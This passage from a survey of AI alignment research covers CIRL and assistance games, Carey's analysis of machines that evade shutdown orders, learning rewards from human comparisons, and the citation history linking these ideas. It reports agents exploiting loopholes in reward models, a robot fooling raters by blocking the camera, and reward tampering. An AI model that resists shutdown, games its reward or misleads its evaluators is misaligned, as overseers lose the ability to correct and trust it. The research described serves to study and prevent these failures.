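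An incorrect model can reverse this. Suppose the greenhouse robot assumes that its owner's preferences depend only on the amount of water, so that more is always better or always worse. It can explain an order for the most water or the least, but not an order for a medium amount, which is never the best choice under such a preference. If the owner orders a medium amount because the plants need it, the robot won't obey. In simulations, robots that were missing features of what people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually got the full benefit of acting on their own judgment. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err toward the more complex model.

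They also compared ways of summarizing the evidence. One robot used a point estimate, the value of θ that made the human's orders most probable. If it misjudged how error-prone the human was, its estimate changed only in scale, so its choices stayed the same. The theoretically optimal robot used the mean of a full distribution over θ, and the same misjudgment could change its choices. So keeping a distribution is not always safer when the model of the human may be wrong.

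Milli and colleagues also used the point estimate to test for missing features. After a single order, a robot that uses this estimate and has the right features should nearly always agree with that order. They had the robot obey its first ten orders, check how often it would have chosen the ordered action based on that order alone, and keep obeying if the agreement was poor. In simulations, this removed much of the harm from missing features. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described an error that such tests would miss. Suppose a human always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats both as the same action and the robot always performs the worse one. The robot would predict every order perfectly and pass the test, even though it never did what the human ordered.

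Carey's main example is a programming mistake. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 or −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and the human knows which is true. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average to about −1.05 even if the human always gives the best orders.

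Letting the human order a shutdown changes nothing, because the faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping. Hard-coding the machine to obey the order does help, because the human can then ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that starts on the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty machine will take a route on which the human can't give the order, if there is one. Carey tried rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, correct machines also shut down and produce nothing. If the reward equals what the machine would otherwise expect, the scheme works only as long as the machine loses something by avoiding the order.

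A defender of the CIRL approach could answer that Carey's machine isn't uncertain enough. Suppose it gave a 1% chance to the sign being wrong, and knew that the human gives a mistaken shutdown order one time in 200. By Bayes' rule, a shutdown order would raise that 1% to about 50%, and the machine would then expect to lose about 11 by continuing, so it would stop. This works for an error that somebody thought of in advance. Carey responds to this kind of argument by saying that no machine can reason over every possible error, and that designers should add a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The module would have to override the machine's other decisions, and the machine would need some small reason to keep it. Carey thought such a system could be described within the CIRL framework.

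### Behavior does not reveal preferences by itself

Every result so far assumes something about how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a machine can't get this assumption from behavior. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns a reward function into behavior. Consider a gardener who waters at noon, when much of the water evaporates:

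| What the gardener wants | How the gardener plans |
|---|---|
| Healthy plants | Well, except for a mistake about the best time |
| To water at noon | Perfectly |
| Dead plants | As badly as possible |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit that no goal affects |

All four pairs can predict the same watering. Any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found arises even when people plan perfectly, but observing them in enough different environments can remove most of it. This doesn't necessarily help when people are irrational, because their planner is also unknown.

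When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that doing so here leads to the wrong explanation. The second explanation in the table needs little more than a description of the behavior itself, since it rewards whatever the gardener does. A realistic account of human wants and errors is much longer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any such account gives an opposite account that is hardly any longer. These claims are only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

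CIRL avoids the problem by assuming that the human acts at least roughly in favor of θ, which rules out the gardener who wants dead plants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a "normative assumption" and accept that any workable method needs one. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions, and designers might be able to give them to a machine. The result therefore doesn't prevent designers from building assistants, but it means a machine can't discover from behavior alone that its designers chose the wrong assumption.

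*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the often false assumption that people already know what they want. In its model, a robot helps someone play a set of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the player learns which ones are good only by playing. The player may choose a machine to learn about it, so a robot that treats each choice as a sign of settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions.

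### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Researchers now usually call CIRL games assistance games. Rohin Shah and colleagues made the practical case for them in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In reward learning, a system first infers a reward function and then maximizes it. In an assistance game, one policy does both, so the machine can plan around what it will learn later. For example, a robot courier that doesn't yet know where its owner will be at noon can make the owner's sandwich first and ask for the address when it is ready to leave. Shah and colleagues showed that once designers fix a model of the human, finding the best assistant means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

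For years, researchers could solve cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version of the game Minecraft in which a human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the building and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

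Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but the assistant did almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places the wrong block, so early in training it learned to leave the blocks alone. Even after careful tuning, it built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warned could be dangerous because it might give the assistant a reason to keep the human from building.

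Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct. The network in AssistanceZero therefore makes four predictions from the history so far:

- which action to take
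- how much reward will follow
- what the human will do next
- how probable each type of block is at each position in the finished house

The last of these is a distribution over goals, which the network learns to produce without applying Bayes' rule explicitly. During training, the search averages each possible move's reward over this distribution. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so the network had learned to act helpfully under uncertainty without searching at each move.

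The assistant also needed a realistic model of a human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behavior. Models that maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with search matched people's speed and predicted their actions nearly as well as imitation alone. It also generally produced the best assistants. The result supports the critics' point that a wrong model of the human makes a worse assistant, though here the designers could measure the error.

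With this model of the human, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built more like today's language models. One learned to predict human building moves, and the other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant:

| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the human | 240 | 2.3% |
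| Further trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator, and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the human broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

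The comparison has gaps because the imitator learned from only nine sessions with an expert assistant, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a system trained on people's comparisons of answers, since the usual method is hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so it started with a good idea of what people might want. Critics of assistance games expect this condition to fail outside the laboratory.

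### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a language model this way. Written descriptions of tasks would replace θ, and a second model would play a user who has one of these tasks in mind. A third model, which could read the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge.

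Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the framework to existing language models without further training. Their system, REVOIR, decides whether to ask about an ambiguous request or act on it:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The system proposes some questions, simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, and estimates how good its response would be after hearing it.
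3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering, and asks only if the result is better than acting now.

This is the courier's calculation, with a language model supplying the pool of goals, the probabilities and the utilities. It also covers users who can correct the assistant afterward. If the owner can redirect a courier that has gone to the wrong address, and the late sandwich is still worth 0.85, then guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. That is more than the 0.9 from phoning ahead, so the courier shouldn't phone. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR likewise found that asking often had no advantage over answering and accepting a correction.

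On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make up the difference by reasoning longer, and they asked fewer questions when they did.

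Language models also played the users in these tests, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made REVOIR's internal model of the user different from the simulated user it interacted with. REVOIR's probabilities are also rough. It has a language model score each interpretation in words, because the probabilities that such models assign to text shift with typos and length. REVOIR can only weigh interpretations that the language model has listed, so if the user means something else, it may ask a well-chosen question about the wrong interpretations.

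## Reward models trained on human comparisons

While CIRL games were still limited to tiny worlds, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found a simpler way for people to teach goals to much larger learning systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watch pairs of short video clips and say which behavior is better. One can view this as a CIRL game in which the human's only move is to state such preferences.

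The method suits tasks that people can't easily demonstrate or define but can recognize when done. Anyone can see whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a backflip, but few people could steer it through one. A person could reward the robot directly, as AIXI's users are supposed to do, but might have to watch hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a network that predicts people's judgments, and used its predictions as the reward.

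### Three processes at once

The policy is one neural network and the reward model is another. The reward model gives a number to each moment of behavior, based on what the agent observes and does. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded behavior. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
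3. A training program adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

People compare clips of the agent's new behavior, their judgments improve the reward model, and the improved model changes what the policy learns. Contractors made most of the comparisons. They had a short description of each task, took three to five seconds per pair, and judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

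### From comparisons to scores

People answer "left" or "right", but reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. Let *R*(σ) be the total of the reward model's numbers over a clip σ. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)}+e^{R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2))}}$$

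The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. If the clips score 3 and 2, the difference is 1, and the model gives the first clip about a 73% chance of being preferred (2.718 / 3.718). A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo rating used in chess is closely related, and a score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The formula also has the same exponential form as Ramachandran and Amir's assumption about how experts choose actions.

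The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If someone prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Because it gives each option a single score, it can't represent someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The training program looks for the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable, by minimizing

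$$\text{loss}=-\sum\big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all recorded pairs. μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if they chose clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the person chose clip 1. The pair then adds 0.31 to the loss if they chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2.

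One careless answer could distort the scores, because a wrong answer about two clips whose scores differ by 10 would add 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which replaces *P* with 0.9*P* + 0.05. The same wrong answer then adds only about 3.

Comparisons give little information about how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that people give the same answer whether the two clips have rewards of 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the size of the gap only indirectly, for example from comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

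### What the agents learned

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They then taught behaviors for which no reward function existed:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but often below training on the true reward |
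| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Flips repeatedly and lands upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stays level for much of the time |

Teaching the robot to backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. Human feedback had become cheap enough that using much less of it would save little money.

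Agents trained on human comparisons sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. The contractors favored any progress toward passing, which gave the agent something to learn from. In Q\*bert, however, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

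The agent learns what its raters favor, which may not be what its designers want. Ibarz and colleagues found that a person judging clips of Montezuma's Revenge penalized deaths, which the game's own score does not, and that the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes do better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In addition, between 5% and 10% of the human answers were plain mistakes.

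Raters can judge only what they see. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had the same weakness, but the robot didn't need a plan to deceive anyone, because training strengthened whatever movements people approved of.

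### What the three reward models were for

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They drew the samples with replacement, so a comparison might appear twice in one sample and not at all in another. The predictions of such a group of models, called an ensemble, tend to be similar where there are many comparisons and to differ where there are few. The ensemble is a crude version of Dewey's distribution over utility functions, with three candidates of equal weight.

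The system computed the reward by putting the three models' outputs on a common scale and averaging them. The policy received only the average, so scores of 5, 5 and 5 had the same effect on it as scores of 0, 5 and 10.

The system used the disagreement between the models only to choose questions. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip people would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most:

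| Chance that people prefer the left clip, according to each model | Average | Priority as a question |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | Low |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | Low |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | High |

In the second row, all three models predict that people will be evenly split. The clips may be equally good, or people may want different things, and the average score doesn't distinguish between these cases. In the third row, the models have learned different things from their samples, so another human comparison should help.

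Ramachandran and Amir had shown that averaging loses nothing if no more evidence about the goal will arrive. Here more evidence arrives, but the policy can't plan for it. Dewey's courier phones its owner as part of its own plan, whereas in this method a separate part of the training program chooses the questions and the policy learns to maximize the current average.

The models may also disagree about questions whose answers are of little use. For example, the three models might disagree about which of two falls is worse when the robot has already learned not to fall. Christiano and colleagues called their rule of choosing questions by disagreement a crude approximation and wrote that they would ideally choose by the expected value of the answer. In some tasks, the rule gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice and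 slowed the reward model's updates, so they used a single model. Developers who later applied the method to language models kept the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula and reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, but usually not the ensemble.

### What happens when people stop answering

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The worst failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

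The early comparisons show only the clumsy behavior of an untrained policy. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explained that its predictions may be too high, which encourages the agent to learn strange behavior. Even unbiased predictions would cause trouble. Suppose 100 untried behaviors are all worth 0, and the reward model assigns 1 to half of them and −1 to the other half. Its average error is zero, but a policy that maximizes predicted reward will choose a behavior rated at 1. If people are still comparing clips, they will soon see that behavior, and their judgments will lower its predicted reward.

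On the robotics tasks, judging single moments instead of short clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Christiano and colleagues also tried giving the reward model the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparisons. This worked much worse on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

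Ibarz and colleagues tested what a finished reward model had learned. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using demonstrations by an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most runs, a program made these comparisons using the true score. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, although a complete reward model should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, its predicted reward kept rising while its true score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the reward model.

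Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. When the comparisons continued, people or the program could favor other behavior once the agent began to use a loophole. An agent's good performance therefore doesn't prove that its reward model describes the task correctly, because the model may be accurate only for the kinds of behavior the agent tried.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argued in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that a method whose reward model can't train a new agent has only used a reward function as an aid to learning a policy, and hasn't really learned one. In tests on a simulated running robot, they gave the original agent more practice without collecting more comparisons. That agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse. Most of the comparisons now showed two good runs, so the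 reward model had probably learned too little about how to get from bad running to good.

McKinney and colleagues also built a small world of two rooms in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent spent little time in the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and a single reward model sometimes gave places there a very high reward by accident. Some new agents trained on such a model earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging five independent errors of similar size cuts the typical error by more than half. The ensemble therefore helped even though the method neither measured disagreement among the models nor made the agent cautious. The researchers warned that averaging might not work in larger settings.

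### Separating what to achieve from how to achieve it

In 2018, a group at DeepMind developed the method into a research program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of how to create agents that behave as their users intend, and credits Dewey with the first formal treatment of it. In its approach, a reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and an agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

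This separation helps designers diagnose failures. If an agent behaves badly while earning a high predicted reward, the reward model is at fault, and if the predicted reward is low too, the policy hasn't learned well enough. Leike and colleagues also expected that designers could replace the agent with a more capable one. The experiments with frozen reward models show a limit to this advantage, because a more capable agent may also be better at finding loopholes in the reward model. Leike and colleagues therefore recommended that people keep giving feedback throughout training.

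The first of the program's two assumptions is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues supported it by noting that most people can learn what others want, and that neural networks learn other vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labeled examples. Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard's smile-recognizing machines also applies here. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that networks do poorly on unfamiliar inputs, but considered this compatible with their assumption.

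The second assumption is that for many tasks, such as the backflip, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as working out the answer. Leike and colleagues argued that the assumption still holds if the user also asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

Leike and colleagues also gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behavior is possible. The function rewards the agent only if its history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. The proof is correct but, like the proof in Dewey's draft that every agent maximizes some utility function, gives little help to designers, who would have to know in advance which histories are acceptable. They recognized that the practical questions were whether a network could represent such a function,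 learn it from a feasible amount of feedback, and apply it correctly to new situations.

They distinguished between two ways for an agent to get reward it doesn't deserve. In "reward gaming" it exploits an error in the reward model, as the Atari agents did. In "reward tampering" it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the reward model's code. A better reward model can solve reward gaming but not necessarily reward tampering. One remedy they proposed for tampering is an agent that judges predicted events by its current reward model, just as Dewey's courier judges them by its current standard.

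The program was more ambitious about uncertainty than the 2017 method. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to estimate their uncertainty. They wanted to use these estimates to choose informative questions, as Christiano and colleagues had tried to do, and to let the agent hand a decision to a person or choose a cautious action when it met something unlike its training data. The second use also requires a rule for when to be cautious, which a distribution over reward functions doesn't supply. Leike and colleagues considered ensembles a strong baseline, but concluded that handling unfamiliar situations reliably would take better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

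Leike and colleagues had reservations about CIRL as a practical method. Designers who use it have to specify a prior over reward functions instead of a single reward function. CIRL also assumes that the human knows the true reward function, but a person who knew it might just give it to the machine. Real users are often unaware of many of their own preferences and may find it easier to express them through choices. Leike and colleagues kept the idea of an agent that works toward a reward function it can't observe. They set aside the question of whose preferences should count and considered only one agent with one user.

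### Using agents to judge other agents

Leike and colleagues proposed "recursive reward modeling" for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge in a few seconds. The user first trains an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge the work of a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

In one example, a user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel but doesn't have time to read every draft. Assistant agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user compares drafts using their reports. Each report is easier to produce than a novel, so the user can train the assistants first. As the tasks become harder, the assistants do a larger share of the judging.

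The reports have to cover everything the user cares about. If none of them mentions the dialogue, the writing agent has no reason to make it good and may sacrifice it for a better plot. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose how to divide up the judging and another to point out what the proposal misses. They left open whether small errors by the early assistants would grow in the agents those assistants help train, or whether later stages could correct them.

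## Which ideas were passed on and which were found independently

The most direct evidence that reward modeling descends from the 2011 proposals is a short passage in which Leike and colleagues name Dewey's paper as the first formal treatment of the alignment problem. They say the CIRL paper and later work by Everitt and Hutter refined it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't cite Dewey when they introduced CIRL, so "refined" may mean that CIRL improves on Dewey's idea, not that it was derived from it. Even a citation shows only that researchers knew of earlier work, not that they needed it. When there is no citation, colleagues may still have passed the idea on, or two groups may have reached similar designs without any contact.

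### What the papers cite

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on the long-term importance of the problem. They do not cite Dewey, Hibbard or MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute).

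"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) draws its technical material from work outside the 2011 AGI conference. It takes the problem of inferring rewards from Russell, Ng and Abbeel, and it extends Ramachandran and Amir's result that a machine that will get no more information about the reward can plan with the mean reward function. It also discusses a 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues in which a machine helps a person whose goal it can't observe. That model treats the person as part of the environment, so the person has no incentive to teach. From economics, the paper takes the case of an employer who designs incentives for an employee with different interests. It notes that a machine has no such interests of its own, and that its goal goes wrong only because its designers can't write down the right one.

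These sources are enough to build CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". That also fairly describes what Dewey wanted, but a reader of the inverse reinforcement learning literature could have reached the same goal without reading him.

Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who published it in 2012 and 2014, and collect feedback much as Aaron Wilson and colleagues did in 2012. Akrour's group had also learned a reward function from people's preferences, but only for small problems and with hand-written features. It asked people to compare whole runs. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human effort. Wilson's group used Bayesian inference to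 work out what policy a person had in mind, then acted on the most probable answer. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom for the worry about misaligned objectives and CIRL as a wider framework, but they don't cite Dewey or Hibbard.

At least two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, knew the AGI papers, though. A year earlier, they had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of practical safety problems. It lists Dewey's paper among its sources on wireheading and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* among those on how to avoid it. It also cites Hibbard for the idea of rewarding an agent for the future states it predicts, so that designers can penalize a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carries it out. It recommends experiments with more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

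The same survey suggests giving an agent a probability distribution over reward functions. The prior would reflect that a random change to the world is more likely to be bad than good, which would give the agent a reason to avoid large side effects. This is Dewey's central idea used for a new purpose, but the passage doesn't cite him. Amodei and colleagues cited Dewey's paper on what goes wrong with reward but left out its proposed remedy.

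Leike and colleagues credit Dewey, but they too cite other work for several related ideas. Their classification of the ways an agent might tamper with its reward cites Ring and Orseau on corrupted observations and Armstrong on corrupted feedback. Their discussion of uncertainty cites research on Bayesian neural networks, choosing informative questions and detecting unfamiliar inputs, but not Dewey. They cite papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Omohundro from 2007 and 2008 for the argument that an agent has no reason to change its reward function if it plans with its current one. Dewey and Hibbard had both used that argument, but it predates their papers.

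Everitt and Hutter are the exception. They describe value learning as an attempt to combine the convenience of reward with the safety of Hibbard's agents, which care about the state of the world. They also name inverse reinforcement learning as a concrete way to do this, and dismiss Dewey's and Bostrom's suggestions as "speculative or vague".

| Paper | Cites Dewey's value learner | Cites Hibbard's model-based utility | Main source of its method |
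|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and Hutter, 2016 | Yes, as the origin of value learning | Yes | Dewey, Hibbard and Armstrong |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | No | No | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Yes, on wireheading | Yes, on avoiding wireheading | A survey, with no single method |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | Preference learning |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, as the first formal treatment | No | The 2017 method |

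### Bostrom and Soares as intermediaries

All five papers in the table cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so people who never cited Dewey could have learned his ideas there. LessWrong's entry on value learning credits the proposal to Dewey and adds that Bostrom discusses it at length in the book. The book also contains a version of Dewey's case against reward. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, cites its twelfth chapter for the claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker behaves as intended only until it can seize control of its reward channel.

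Dewey's ideas may therefore have reached Berkeley and OpenAI through the book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite it for the importance of the problem, and Christiano and colleagues cite it for the danger of badly chosen objectives, but neither group cites it for a method.

MIRI took up both 2011 proposals early. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cited Dewey and Hibbard together for a goal system that values states of affairs instead of reward. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asked how a machine could reliably learn what to value. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Soares's paper was the last of six reports that set out the institute's research agenda.

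Soares points out that nobody can write down a rule for recognizing a cat in a video, but engineers can train a program to do it from labeled examples. He proposes learning values the same way, from rated outcomes instead of labeled images. This is closer to a modern reward model than Dewey's formula is, because Dewey did not specify the rule for evidence and Soares suggests what it might be. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, treats Dewey's formula as an early attempt to formalize Soares's question. He calls it a reasonable but very general start, since it provides no way to judge whether a utility function is correct.

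Soares's system can also have a reason to remove its own learning mechanism. It rates outcomes and changes its ratings when new labeled examples arrive. Suppose it gives a high rating to a world full of mechanical dolls that look happy, but predicts that further examples would lower that rating. By its current ratings, learning from those examples would lead to a worse world with fewer dolls. A value learner with coherent probabilities avoids this problem because it would already have lowered its rating of the dolls. Soares knew of no complete solution for his design.

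He also extended the problem of matching a description to a model, which Hibbard had left to an unspecified algorithm. A match that is correct at the start can fail because the system learns more. In his example, programmers train a system to make diamond by labeling outcomes according to how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may no longer find any carbon in its model, and would then rate nearly every outcome the same.

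Soares wanted the system to notice what its examples leave open and to ask about it. He worried that it might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation, and ask whether happy-looking figures need brains only after the programmers had lost interest. Dewey's rule would make a machine skip questions that can't affect its choice, but questions about wind can affect it if many of the utility functions in its pool depend on the wind. The courier asks a sensible question because its designers gave it only two sensible goals to choose between.

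Soares's report cites Hibbard mainly as a warning. Soares argues that a machine based on Hibbard's 2001 column would mass-produce cheap dolls that mimic human emotion, and adds in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged this flaw. Hibbard's 2012 retraction describes a different error, that the machine would alter people to make them easier to please.

### People who worked on both

Three researchers link Hutter's group to reward modeling. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a formal definition of machine intelligence with Hutter in 2007. Jan Leike worked with Hutter on the limits of AIXI. Legg and Leike then joined Christiano and Amodei on the 2017 paper about human comparisons. Tom Everitt, Hutter's coauthor on value reinforcement learning, finished a thesis on safe AI at the Australian National University in 2018 and helped write DeepMind's reward modeling research program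 with Leike and Legg the same year.

Laurent Orseau, who described the delusion box with Ring in 2011, wrote a paper with Everitt and Legg in 2017 about agents whose reward signal is corrupted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2017 paper on comparisons and the 2018 program all thank him for comments. The people who developed reward modeling could therefore consult one of the discoverers of the wireheading results, whether or not they cited him.

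Ties to MIRI are looser. Dewey was affiliated with the institute when he published his paper on the value learner. Hibbard's known connection is a prize the institute gave him in 2012, after he had argued with Yudkowsky for years. In 2016, Leike wrote a game theory paper with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who both helped write MIRI's research agendas.

The most suggestive link is between Dewey and Russell. In 2015 they published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with the physicist Max Tegmark. Russell co-wrote the CIRL paper a year later, so he knew of Dewey even though that paper doesn't mention him. Dewey may well have described the value learner to Russell. But Russell had posed the problem of inferring rewards 13 years before Dewey's paper, and Dewey's paper cites the AI textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, so influence may have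 run in both directions.

By the middle of 2016 these researchers also shared advisers and funding. Amodei and colleagues thank Dewey and Hadfield-Menell for discussions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, helped fund the CIRL paper and supported Christiano's work on the survey. The groups therefore probably knew each other's general concerns, but these contacts don't show that one group took any particular piece of mathematics from another.

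### Hibbard's modeled raters and reward models

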